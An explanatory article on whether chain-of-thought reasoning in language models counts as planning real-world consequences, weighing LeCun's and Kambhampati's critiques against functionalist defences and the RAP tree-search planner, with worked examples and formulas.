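# Does chain-of-thought reasoning in language models amount to planning real-world consequences?

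## What chain of thought, planning and consequence modelling mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. Since about 2022, developers have had these models write out intermediate steps before answering a question or taking an action. This text is called a chain of thought, or reasoning trace. It often reads like a person thinking ahead, as in "If I do this, that will happen, so I should do the other thing first."

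Researchers disagree about whether it works that way. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, said in an April 2026 lecture that almost none of today's "agentic" systems can predict the outcome of their actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Other researchers consider the written steps a simulation of outcomes, and therefore a form of planning. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "planning", which has an exact meaning in computer science and a loose one elsewhere.

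### How a language model writes

The unit of text is the token, a word or a piece of one. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the program around it draws one and appends it, and the whole computation runs again on the longer text. In symbols:

$$x_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_t$ are the tokens so far, including the user's question, and $p$ is the probability distribution over the next token. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, describe the simplest version, in which the program always takes the most probable word. Usually the program samples from $p$ instead, so the same question can produce different texts. Because $p$ depends on all the earlier tokens, a sentence such as "the cup is now on the table" becomes part of the input for everything after it.

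The model computes the distribution from the input through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and these vectors are called hidden states. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) writes $H_i^k$ for the vector of token $i$ at layer $k$. It studies Qwen3-32B, an open 64-layer model from the Chinese company Alibaba. After the top layer, a matrix turns the last vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and rescaling the scores gives the probabilities. A hidden state can hold information that never appears in the model's output text. Researchers look for this information by training probes, small models that try to predict a particular fact from the vectors.

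A language model has the same number of layers however hard the question is. Dawid and LeCun list the constant number of computational steps between input and output as a limit of most current machine learning systems. Generating extra text gets round this limit because each additional token brings another pass through all the layers. A chain of thought therefore adds computation, and it also puts content where later tokens can use it. One way to separate these two effects is to replace the reasoning with filler tokens, meaningless marks such as dots, which add computation without adding useful content.

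### From worked examples to reasoning models

Before chain-of-thought prompting, Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate computations on "scratchpads", mostly for computer programs, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The name "chain of thought" and the standard method come from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a handful of worked examples before the question. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The example doesn't just give the answer, 11, but explains that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. With eight such examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model achieved the best score to date on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The method made small models perform worse, because they wrote what Wei and colleagues call "fluent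 but illogical" chains. Researchers then found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could trigger the same behaviour without examples, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023).

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought without the examples or the instruction, because developers train them to write at length, usually by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, often by checking the final answer, and training makes the kind of text that scored well more probable. Xu and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1 as the typical example. When the score depends only on the final answer, training favours whatever text tends to come before right answers, which may be an accurate simulation or something else that happens to help.

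Many recent models have a thinking mode, a switch that turns the chain of thought on or off. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's developers trained one model to do both, using a mixture of "thinking" and "non-thinking" answers. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the software turns thinking off by inserting an empty thinking block before the answer, after which the model has learned to respond directly. Researchers can therefore ask the same model the same question with and without a chain of thought.

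*Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of agents must deal with a bomb whose condition changes, compares results with different amounts of thinking. Over 216 episodes per setting, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens, and 59.7% with no cap. Compared with no thinking, capped thinking cut timeouts from 75 to 41, but wrong actions rose from 97 to 109. Limited reasoning therefore got more teams to act without reducing the number of wrong actions, so a higher success rate does not by itself show better foresight.

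Switching a model's thinking mode on or off can also change more than whether it writes out reasoning. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) covers 21 open models that take inputs such as images and video, 13 of which have an official thinking mode. Several of those 13 scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower on images and video when given a thinking prompt with an empty thought than with thinking turned off, although they wrote no reasoning in either case.

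### States, world models and plans

Planning in the technical sense owes nothing to language models. It starts from a state, a description of how things stand at one moment that is complete enough to work out what an action would change. In classical planning, the oldest and strictest version, a state is a set of facts. *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) sets out the usual bookkeeping: each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out, plus a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one in which every goal condition holds. *LLM+P* (2023) packs the effects of all the actions into a single transition function $f$, which takes the current state and an action and returns the next state:

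$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

A world model is anything that can serve as $f$. In classical planning, a person writes it by hand. LeCun wants machines to learn it, but he defines it the same way. In a lecture quoted by Brown University, he described a system that takes the current state of the world and an action "that you imagine taking", and predicts the resulting state. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties that distinguish a world model from other predictors: its predictions depend on the action, it can run for many steps in a row, and some decision uses the result. A weather forecast lacks the first property because it doesn't depend on what the listener does.

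Running $f$ repeatedly, with each predicted state as the input for the next step, produces a rollout, and errors in one step carry into the next. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how much performance a planner can lose because its world model is imperfect. The limit grows in proportion to the number of steps. The proof covers one family of learned models and assumes that each action has exactly one outcome.

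With these pieces, planning is an optimisation problem:

$$(a_0^*, \dots, a_{T-1}^*) = \arg\min_{a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}} C(\hat{s}_T, g), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = f(\hat{s}_t, a_t), \quad \hat{s}_0 = s_0$$

The current state is $s_0$, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and the horizon $T$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. A hat marks a predicted state, so $\hat{s}_T$ is the predicted state at the end of the rollout. The goal is $g$, and the cost $C$ is higher the worse the final state fits the goal. "Arg min" selects the available action sequence with the lowest cost, and the stars mark the chosen sequence.

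*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies nearly this formula to a robot arm. The state and the goal are vectors computed from camera images, and the state also includes the gripper's position. The program searches for actions that minimise the distance between the predicted image vector and the goal's. It samples many action sequences, keeps the best, samples again around those, and produces a plan after a few rounds. The arm executes only the first action, then the camera takes a new picture and the planning starts over.

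LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) adds up the cost of every state along the way, not just the last, which matters when damage done along the way would not show in the final state. A good prediction model $f$ does not guarantee a good cost function $C$. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) identifies this gap in V-JEPA-type planners, which are trained for short-range prediction, whereas planning requires ranking futures by how far they advance towards the goal.

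Lookahead, a weaker notion than planning, means representing a later state or step before choosing the present one. A chess player who sees that a knight move gives check has looked ahead, but she has planned only if she also compared that move with others.

### Four requirements

Consequence modelling, as the term is used here, requires four things together:

1. The model represents the state.
2. It predicts what each candidate action would do to that state.
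3. It compares the predicted outcomes with the goal.
4. That comparison decides what it chooses.

This working definition draws on classical planning and LeCun's definition of a world model. It follows the cycle in LeCun's position paper quite closely: perceive the state, propose actions, simulate them, evaluate the predicted outcomes, search for better actions, and act. A state may be a vector, a list of facts or an English sentence. The forecast must affect the choice, so a model that accurately describes how each option would turn out, but then picks the one it always picks, has not planned.

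### A cup on a book

Suppose a cup filled to the brim stands on a book on a table. The goal is to get the book out without a spill. This goal has two conditions, "book out" and "table dry", and a simple penalty for a state is the number of conditions it fails to meet.

| Option | Action | Predicted state afterwards | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none yet | cup full and on the book; book on the table; table dry | 1 |
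| Pull at once | pull the book | book out; cup on its side; table wet | 1 |
| Lift first | lift the cup | cup full and in the hand; nothing on the book; table dry | 1 |
| Lift first | set the cup down beside the book | cup full and on the table; nothing on the book; table dry | 1 |
| Lift first | pull the book | book out; cup full and on the table; table dry | 0 |

After one action the two options tie, because pulling the book frees it but wets the table, while lifting the cup spills nothing but leaves the book stuck. Only a three-step rollout separates them. It gives a higher score to lifting the cup first, since the table stays wet once the water has spilled.

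The prediction can be coarse and need not include which way the coffee would run. In an interview that Gamble published as *AI for the Real World*, LeCun makes the same point with a pen balanced on a hand. One can predict that the pen will fall, but not in which direction.

A classical planning problem would include a rule against pulling a book with something on top of it, so a solver could find the plan without any information about cups. This problem has no such rule, so the model must itself predict that a sharp pull will upset a full cup.

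### Three texts, one answer

Imagine that a model gets this problem and answers, "Lift the cup off first, then take the book." The text before the answer could be any of the three below, each 35 words or dots long. One possibility is a text that computes the states:

> The full cup is standing on the book. Pulling the book out now would tip the cup and spill the coffee, which would miss the goal. Lifting the cup onto the table first uncovers the book and keeps the cup full. Pulling the book out then leaves the table dry.

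Or the model might write something that merely sounds like a plan:

> Let me think carefully. I should consider every option and weigh the risks before acting. There are several approaches here. A good plan takes things in the right order. I will go step by step.

Or the text might be filler:

> ..... ..... ..... ..... ..... ..... .....

The plan-sounding text doesn't mention the cup, the book or any consequence, so it would fit equally well before an unrelated question. The dots have no content, but they give the model 35 more passes through its layers.

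The correct answer can follow any of them. "Move the thing on top first" is common advice, and a model that has absorbed it can repeat it without predicting anything. LeCun describes this route as a reactive policy, which goes straight from the state to an action, $a = A(s)$, without simulation. Developers can train such a policy to reproduce actions that full planning found earlier, so its behaviour looks planned even though it does no planning when it acts.

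The opposite error is just as easy to make, because a model that writes only dots might still carry a good prediction of the spill in its hidden states. Text that works out what happens when the cup is lifted may also have no effect on the choice, if that choice was in effect fixed before the model wrote anything.

A chain of thought can contain faulty reasoning and still end in the right answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led Google's LaMDA to correct answers on GSM8K and found that 48 were sound, while two had reached the right number by coincidence. Such coincidences are rare in arithmetic because a wrong step usually spoils the result. Faulty reasoning is much more likely to end in the right choice between two actions, since a random guess is right half the time.

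A paired test makes a model less likely to pass by luck or habit. It consists of two nearly identical questions whose right answers differ because one fact differs, and the model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. In the cup example, the second question could put the book on top of the full cup, so that the book should come off before the cup is lifted. A model that passes many such pairs is at least responding to the described state. To find out whether the written text played any part in that, researchers also have to probe the model's hidden states, or alter the text and see whether the choice changes.

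### Consciousness and usefulness

Two other questions tend to get mixed up with this one. The first is whether language models are conscious, which is separate because planning is defined without reference to consciousness. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) defines a classical planning problem by its facts, its actions, and its initial and goal states, and does not include experience in the definition. A short program that solves block-stacking puzzles by search meets all four requirements, yet hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. Conscious people also do a great deal from habit, without planning it.

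The other question is whether the models are useful, which LeCun separates from his criticism. He told Gamble, whose firm has invested in his company, that today's models are useful and have a market, but that they will "absolutely" not lead to human-level intelligence. A table of good advice can be useful without predicting anything. A system that plans in the full sense can still be worse than useless if its world model is wrong. If it predicts that the cup will stay upright when the book moves, it will compare the options, choose to pull the book because that is quicker, and spill the cup.

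## The case that chain of thought is not planning

Two computer scientists have made most of this case. Yann LeCun thinks language models have no model of the world to plan with. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, thinks they produce text that resembles plans and that nobody should trust this text without checking it. Different evidence would refute each claim, although the two sound similar.

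LeCun has a financial interest in the outcome. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which builds the kind of system he recommends and had raised over $1 billion by April 2026, according to Brown University. His bluntest recent remarks on chain of thought come from the interview with Gamble, whose firm has invested in AMI. But he published most of his argument in 2022, before AMI existed, while he worked at Meta.

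### Search needs something to search

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that a system acting "in the real world or the digital world" must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). He asked how anyone could otherwise make sure that it acts safely or finishes the task.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong even by LeCun's own account. The reactive policy in his 2022 paper acts without predicting anything, yet it can do well in situations like those it learned from. Prediction matters most when the situation is new. In LeCun's example, a self-driving system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of trials to learn that driving too fast into a bend ends badly, while a person can predict this from a rough grasp of physics.

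He then argues that reasoning is a kind of search through the predictions of a world model. Language models, he told Gamble, have no such model to search and "just produce an answer, a token". He called chain of thought "a very, very inefficient way of coercing autoregressive prediction systems to basically approach reasoning". (An autoregressive system produces each piece of its output from the pieces before it.) He thus concedes that the extra text brings models closer to reasoning, and part of his complaint is that it does so inefficiently.

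LeCun argues that chain of thought helps a model find better wording, according to a Chinese paraphrase by the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. On this account, it compares which passage sounds more like a good plan but leaves out how the world would change if someone carried the plan out. When a model writes "if I do this, that may happen", LeCun's view is that it is repeating a pattern from its training text, as when it advises walking to a nearby car wash without accounting for the need to get the car there too.

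The argument's weak point is its claim that a language model has no world model to search, since the training procedure does not rule one out. A program that learns to continue stories about spilled coffee might represent cups and tables in its hidden states because this improves its guesses. Whether this happens is an empirical question. LeCun's architecture has a separate part labelled "world model". A language model has no such part, but the same function could be spread through its layers.

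His reason for doubting this is that text leaves too much out. Much of common sense appears in no text, LeCun wrote in 2022, and comes from dealing with the physical world, so what language models pick up is "very shallow". He also has an argument from data volume, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, or roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with about 2 megabytes a second arriving through the optic nerves:

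$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2 \text{ MB/s} \approx 115 \text{ TB}$$

So a small child has taken in as much data through the eyes alone as the largest models get from nearly all public text. The arithmetic is right, but the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a learner learns from them. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and people born blind learn to plan everyday actions without any visual data, though they do have touch and movement. The comparison also applies only to models trained on text alone, and many current models also train on images and video.

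The contrast between how a plan sounds and what it would do also applies better to models trained only to imitate text than to reasoning models. Reasoning models are rewarded for success during training, so outcomes have shaped their text too, though that doesn't make the text a simulation.

LeCun has also made the claim with varying strength. At Brown he said that "almost none" of today's agentic systems can predict the outcomes of their actions. He told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of it. According to the Korea Times summary of his October talk, he said that they don't do it reliably. A few good predictions on unfamiliar problems would disprove the "completely incapable" version, but the only way to settle the reliability version is to measure how often models predict correctly, and on which problems.

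### The exception for code and mathematics

LeCun makes an exception for programming and mathematics. He told Gamble that language models work well in these fields because there "the mere manipulation of symbols is actually kind of the substrate of reasoning".

Suppose a program stores the number 3 as x, and the next line adds 1 to it. The sentence "x is now 4" describes the change completely, because nothing about x exists outside the symbols. But the sentence "the cup is now on the table" leaves out how close the cup is to the edge and whether any coffee spilled, and either could matter for the next action.

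He gave another reason in Seoul, where he said that code and mathematics consist of predictable sequences, while most information in the real world is far less predictable. In the interview that 鉅亨網 reports, he also said that people can at least check code after the model has written it. These reasons support his exception better when a model only writes code than when it also runs commands. A command to delete a folder is a short string of symbols, but its effect depends on what the folder contains, which the model may never have looked at. LeCun cites a coding agent that wiped a hard drive by mistake. This difference between writing code and acting on a computer may be why he now says "the real world or the digital world".

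If text can hold the whole state of a small program, it can also hold the position in a board game, a stack of labelled blocks, or a timetable. A chain of thought that writes out the state, applies an action and writes out the new state would then be a rollout in the sense defined earlier. So LeCun's argument gives little reason to deny that written reasoning can be planning where text describes the world well, and is strongest where text describes it badly.

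### Errors that multiply

LeCun has a separate argument, from 2023, about length. Suppose that each step of a text goes wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, and that one wrong step ruins the result. The probability that all $n$ steps are right is then

$$P(\text{all right}) = (1-e)^n$$

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), which sets out the argument in order to dispute it, uses an error rate of 1% per token. At that rate, a chain of 100 tokens is correct only about 37% of the time.

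| Error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth allows a chain ten times as long, but at any fixed error rate, a long enough chain will almost certainly fail. This looks like a serious problem for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens.

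The usual reply is that errors aren't independent. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) points out that when a model misreads a constraint early, everything that depends on the constraint tends to fail together, and recommends treating the formula as an intuition pump. This objection is correct, but it matters less than it seems.

The chance that every step is right equals the product of each step's chance of being right given that all the earlier ones were. If each of those conditional chances is $1-e$, the formula is exact, whatever happens after the first mistake. The argument depends instead on the assumptions that the risk of a mistake stays the same from step to step and that a single mistake is fatal.

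*Beyond Exponential Decay* attacks the constant risk. Most tokens, on its account, follow almost automatically from grammar and context, and only a few "key" tokens carry a real decision. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, the estimate becomes

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the two error rates. Take a text of 1,000 tokens with 20 key ones, a 1% error rate on those, and practically none on the rest. The chance of success is then 82%, against 0.004% under the uniform rate. This helps less if harder problems bring more key decisions, since the curve then falls again, with decisions in place of tokens.

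*Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) offers LeCun some support. It hypothesizes that later reasoning steps are less reliable, and derives a chance of success that falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. But because the paper hypothesizes the decline in reliability, partly to make the analysis easier, its result isn't independent evidence that the decline occurs.

The assumption that mistakes are fatal is easier to examine, because *Faith and Fate* (2023) contains a version of the argument without it. Let $s_n$ be the chance of being on the right track after $n$ steps, $\epsilon$ the chance of leaving it at any step, and $c$ the highest possible chance of getting back on it. Then

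$$s_n \le (1-\epsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

and as the chain grows, the upper limit on success settles at $c/(c+\epsilon)$. With a 1% error rate and no recovery, that limit is zero, as LeCun's formula has it. If the model recovers from 1% of its mistakes at each step, the limit is 50%, and at 10% it is 91%, however long the chain. The proof has lucky recoveries in mind, but a model that notices and repairs its mistakes raises $c$ in the same way.

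The argument therefore depends on how often models recover from mistakes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* describes self-correction partway through a text as routine. But *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes how mistakes left in the text can make later ones more likely. In that paper's simplest model, the failure rate at step $t$ is about $\bar{q}(1+c_{\text{ctx}})^{t-1}$, where $\bar{q}$ is the rate when the text contains no errors and $c_{\text{ctx}}$ is the effect of earlier errors. With illustrative values of 1% for $\bar{q}$ and 0.05 for $c_{\text{ctx}}$, the rate would reach about 11% by step 50. The paper fits neither parameter to data.

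A finding about multiplication offers evidence for both sides. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied, so mistakes elsewhere in the answer shouldn't affect it. Yet the two models in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) predicted it more accurately, and with more confidence, after correct digits than after wrong ones. Earlier errors therefore made later ones more likely, but the difference also suggests that the models' hidden states carried some sign of the error, which a model could in principle use to correct itself.

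Even where the formula holds, it describes how reliable the text is, not whether the text is a plan. Rollouts in a learned world model also accumulate errors, and LeCun's design limits their effect by replanning as it goes, as the V-JEPA 2 robot arm does. A language model can limit the effect of its errors in the same way if it reads the result of each command before issuing the next.

### What LeCun would build instead

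The design in the 2022 paper has six parts. A perception module estimates the current state, and a world model predicts how proposed actions would change it. A cost module scores the predicted states, an actor proposes and improves actions, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs. A configurator adjusts the other parts to suit the task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also summarises this design.

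LeCun wants the world model to be a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. "Embedding" is another word for a vector that represents something. Let $x$ be what a camera sees now and $y$ what it sees a moment after action $a$. An encoder, $\text{Enc}$, turns each into a vector, and a predictor, $\text{Pred}$, tries to get from one vector to the other. Training reduces the distance

$$D\big(\text{Enc}(y),\ \text{Pred}(\text{Enc}(x), a)\big)$$

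Because the predictor doesn't have to generate an image of the future, the encoder can drop unpredictable details, such as the ripples on the coffee, and keep the fact that the cup is full.

But if the encoder gives every picture the same vector, the distance is zero and the system has learned nothing. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) describes this failure, called representation collapse, and the usual remedy, which is to add a training term that favors vectors that carry information. To allow for several possible futures, LeCun also gives the predictor an extra input, a latent variable, whose different values lead to different predicted states.

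Planning then means searching for actions with a low total cost $F$ over the predicted states. Every part of the system is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in its input would change its output. The actor can therefore improve a proposed action $a_t$ a little at a time:

$$a_t \leftarrow a_t - \eta\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_t}, \qquad F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(\hat{s}_t)$$

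Here $\eta$ is a small step size. If the action is how fast to pull the book, the actor can use the derivative to work out whether pulling slightly slower would spill less. The derivative doesn't help it choose whether to move the cup or the book first, since there is nothing halfway between the two. LeCun acknowledges this and suggests other search methods for such choices.

LeCun wants machines to plan from the top down, the way a person planning a trip to Paris thinks about the larger steps before any muscle movements. Dawid and LeCun make hierarchical JEPA, a stacked version of JEPA, the central building block of the proposal. The configurator is supposed to split a big task into subgoals, but the 2022 paper leaves open how it would learn to do that and whether anyone can train a hierarchical JEPA from video at all. Robot experiments have since tested simpler versions.

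LeCun also claims that his design would be safer. According to 鉅亨網, the system would simulate candidate action sequences and reject any that break a safety rule, which would make it unable by construction to violate the rules. This guarantee covers only predicted states, so the system could still accept an unsafe plan if its predictions were wrong. LeCun accepts that the world model or the cost function could be wrong, but says that engineers could find and fix such faults, unlike the errors of a language model. His design would still use language models as the interface to people and for work such as code and documents.

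### Kambhampati's argument from retrieval

Kambhampati comes from classical planning, where a short program can check whether a plan reaches the goal. His group wrote *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, cited earlier for its definition of a planning problem. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model does approximate retrieval, meaning that it reassembles text like that in its training data, with no guarantee that the pieces fit the problem.

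This explains why its plans so often look convincing. A model asked how to move house will sensibly mention boxes, a van and keys, which is general knowledge about moving. A workable plan must also have the boxes packed before the van leaves and keep the van keys out of them. Readers fill such gaps without noticing and credit the model for it. The group's main evidence is that models do much worse on block-stacking puzzles when the objects and actions have disguised names, a change that makes no difference to a planning program.

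*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati et al., 2025) argues that the steps a reasoning model writes out need not mean what they appear to mean, because training that rewards only the final answer doesn't check them. When a model writes "wait" or "aha", it has produced a likely token, which alone is not evidence that it has discovered anything. Experiments support this argument by showing that models trained on corrupted traces can still reach correct solutions. People may therefore trust a wrong answer because the text before it looks like careful thought.

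"Need not" is weaker than "does not", however. Where wrong steps tend to spoil the answer, rewarding answers can favour valid steps too.

Kambhampati's remedy, which the 2024 paper calls LLM-Modulo, is to have the language model guess a plan and a set of outside programs, called critics, check it. Some critics check correctness, for example whether each action's preconditions hold at that point in the plan. Others judge style or preference, which a language model may do itself. A controller puts the problems they find into a new prompt, and the loop continues until a plan passes or the attempts run out.

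In the cup example, the model might first propose pulling the book. A critic with the right rules would predict and report that the table would end up wet, and the model might then propose moving the cup. The whole system could meet all four requirements for consequence modelling, but the critic does the predicting and comparing, while the language model supplies candidate actions.

Any plan that passes the critics is correct according to their rules, but the model may never propose a good one, and someone has to supply the rules. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model can help draft the rules for people to check. They don't think a model can replace the critics by reviewing its own plans. In their 2023 experiments, GPT-4 approved too many invalid plans when it did this. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how well current reasoning models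 check themselves.

### Where the two critics disagree

Kambhampati finds that language models do poorly in the kind of domain where LeCun concedes they can do well. A block-stacking puzzle consists entirely of symbols, and text can describe its state completely. If manipulating symbols were enough for reasoning, disguising the names in the puzzle shouldn't matter. LeCun could answer that such puzzles still require search, which he says language models lack, but then he would need a better explanation for making an exception for code and mathematics.

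LeCun and Kambhampati also disagree about where the predictions should come from. LeCun wants machines to learn them from video and other sensory data, because nobody could write down all the rules for a kitchen. Kambhampati is content with written rules, because a program can check a plan against them exactly. His LLM-Modulo has little to offer when nobody can write a critic for an event, such as spilled coffee. A learned world model is better suited to such cases, but it can't certify that a plan is valid.

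If a language model could predict spills in unfamiliar kitchens and choose its actions accordingly, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. Kambhampati would still want something to check the model's plans. He would have to concede part of his argument if a model solved block puzzles of any length without help, regardless of the names used in them. LeCun could reply that block puzzles described in text were never the hard part.

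## The case that chain of thought can be planning

The defenders are less united than the critics, because they don't all defend the same claim. Dubois (2026) argues in *From Tokens to States*, a draft opinion paper directed at LeCun, that language models already are world models of a very restricted kind. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, compares reasoning models to programs that search for moves in poker and Go. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that any sufficiently capable agent must have learned a world model. If language models are such agents, LeCun is wrong that they have no model to search.

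### Judging a process by what it does

Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper is multiplying, even though most of the intermediate results are on the page and not in her head. According to the functional argument, the same is true of planning, so a text meets the definition of planning if it describes the cup as full, predicts the spill and for that reason recommends lifting the cup first, even if a next-token predictor wrote it.

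Dubois makes the same point about world models, writing that the term is "not the name of a specific architecture", so any design that performs the function counts. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies this to text. It defines a "language world model" as a text generator that predicts what an environment, such as web search or a computer terminal, will return, given the history and the current action. On this definition, the sentence "the folder is now empty" can be a prediction, as a vector can.

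Critics reply that a text can describe a process without carrying it out. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a study in which removing half the reasoning steps barely lowered performance. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can mislead readers about how the model reached its answer.

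A functionalist can accept both findings. Even if half the steps are padding, the other half may still affect the choice, and a functionalist wouldn't count text that has no effect on the choice as planning. But the argument then shows only that written reasoning could be planning, not that any given text is.

Brown's comparison starts from the benefits of thinking before acting. In *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, a set of notes on a talk by Brown, Liu compares the extra computation that reasoning models use on each problem to the planning at decision time that helped poker and Go programs. Slides on the same subject from Stanford (2026) begin with a 2015 match in which a poker program lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands. They then cover the gains from search in poker and Go, the question of whether language models have a general way to use more computation per problem, and finally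 chain of thought.

Brown's comparison leaves out the important fact that a language model has to produce its own predictions, which can be wrong. A Go program searches with the exact rules of Go, which programmers gave it, so the positions it predicts are always right. The comparison is good evidence that time to think can help a lot, but extra computation might help even if the text contained no predictions.

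In a podcast interview quoted in Iwasawa's *OpenAIを揺るがしたreasoningモデル開発の裏側* (2025), Brown also says that models "need a certain level of capability" before extra thinking really helps. That would make sense if the chain of thought draws on a world model that must come from earlier training, though a weak model's reasoning could also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as bad arithmetic.

### A planner built around a language model

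Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, built a working planner around a language model. Their method, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), prompts the same model to act as an agent, which suggests or rates actions, and as a world model, which predicts what an action would change. An outside program arranges the predictions in a tree whose nodes are states and whose branches are actions. It explores the tree using Monte Carlo tree search, which returns more often to promising branches but still tries neglected ones.

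Suppose an orange block stands on a blue block, and a red block is on the table. The goal is a tower with orange on red and red on blue. The tempting move is to put orange straight onto red, which meets one of the two goal conditions but traps the red block. One round of the search goes like this:

1. **Selection.** The program walks down the tree, taking at each state $s$ the action $a$ with the highest score:

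$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q$ is the estimated future reward, $N(s)$ counts the visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ counts the times the program has tried the action there, and $w$ sets how strongly the program favours actions it has tried less often. Suppose the program has visited the state with orange in the hand eight times. It stacked orange on red five times ($Q = 1.0$), put it back on blue twice ($Q = 0.2$) and set it on the table once ($Q = 0.8$). With $w = 1$, the scores are 1.64, 1.22 and 2.24, so the program sets orange on the table again.

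2. **Expansion.** With orange now on the table, the program lists the moves that the rules allow, such as picking up red. The language model predicts what each move changes. The program adds the new facts to the state and deletes the ones that no longer hold.

3. **Simulation.** The program continues from a new state, each time taking the move with the best immediate reward, until the goal is met or the tree reaches its depth limit. The language model predicts the changes at every step.

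4. **Back-propagation.** The program passes the rewards back along the path and updates $Q$ for each action on it.

The reward has two parts. One is the log probability that the language model assigns to the move, which serves as a rough guess at how good the move is. The other grows with the number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets, with a very large bonus for meeting them all. After 10 or 20 rounds, the program picks the plan.

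| Job in the block puzzles | Part of the system |
|---|---|
| List the allowed moves | Outside program |
| Predict what a move changes | Language model |
| Keep the state up to date | Outside program |
| Rate how likely a move looks | Language model |
| Compare the state with the goal | Outside program |
| Decide what to explore and which plan to keep | Outside program |

So the outside program did all the searching, and the language model supplied predictions and rough guesses. The combined system meets all four requirements for consequence modelling, but the language model alone, in this set-up, meets only the prediction requirement.

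Hao and colleagues tested LLaMA-33B on 201 puzzles. With ordinary chain of thought, it solved 17% of the two-step puzzles, 2% of the four-step ones and none of the six-step ones. With 20 rounds of RAP, it solved 100%, 88% and 42%. GPT-4, a far stronger model, solved 50%, 63% and 40% with chain of thought, so LLaMA-33B's lead with RAP came almost entirely from the two- and four-step puzzles.

Extra attempts don't explain RAP's gain. LLaMA-33B still solved only 23%, 7% and none of the puzzles when it wrote ten plans for each and needed just one to be correct. But RAP also had a program that excluded illegal moves and checked progress towards the goal, while the ordinary chain of thought had to follow the rules unaided. It's therefore unclear how much of the gain came from the model's predictions and how much came from the program.

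The language model had a much larger role on GSM8K's math word problems, where it split each problem into smaller questions, answered them and rated its own steps. Ten rounds of RAP solved 48.6% of the problems, against 29.4% for a single chain of thought. But a majority vote over ten ordinary chains solved 46.8%, so the tree search added little to the gain from trying several times.

Kambhampati could fairly cite the block-puzzle result in support of his view, since RAP, like his LLM-Modulo, combines exact code with a language model whose guesses are unreliable. LeCun could quote Hao and colleagues, who write that language models "lack an internal world model" and that an ordinary chain of thought lists only actions, without the states between them. But the same model predicted those states well enough to solve puzzles when a prompt asked for them. At least for blocks, then, the model had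 this ability but didn't use it in an ordinary chain of thought.

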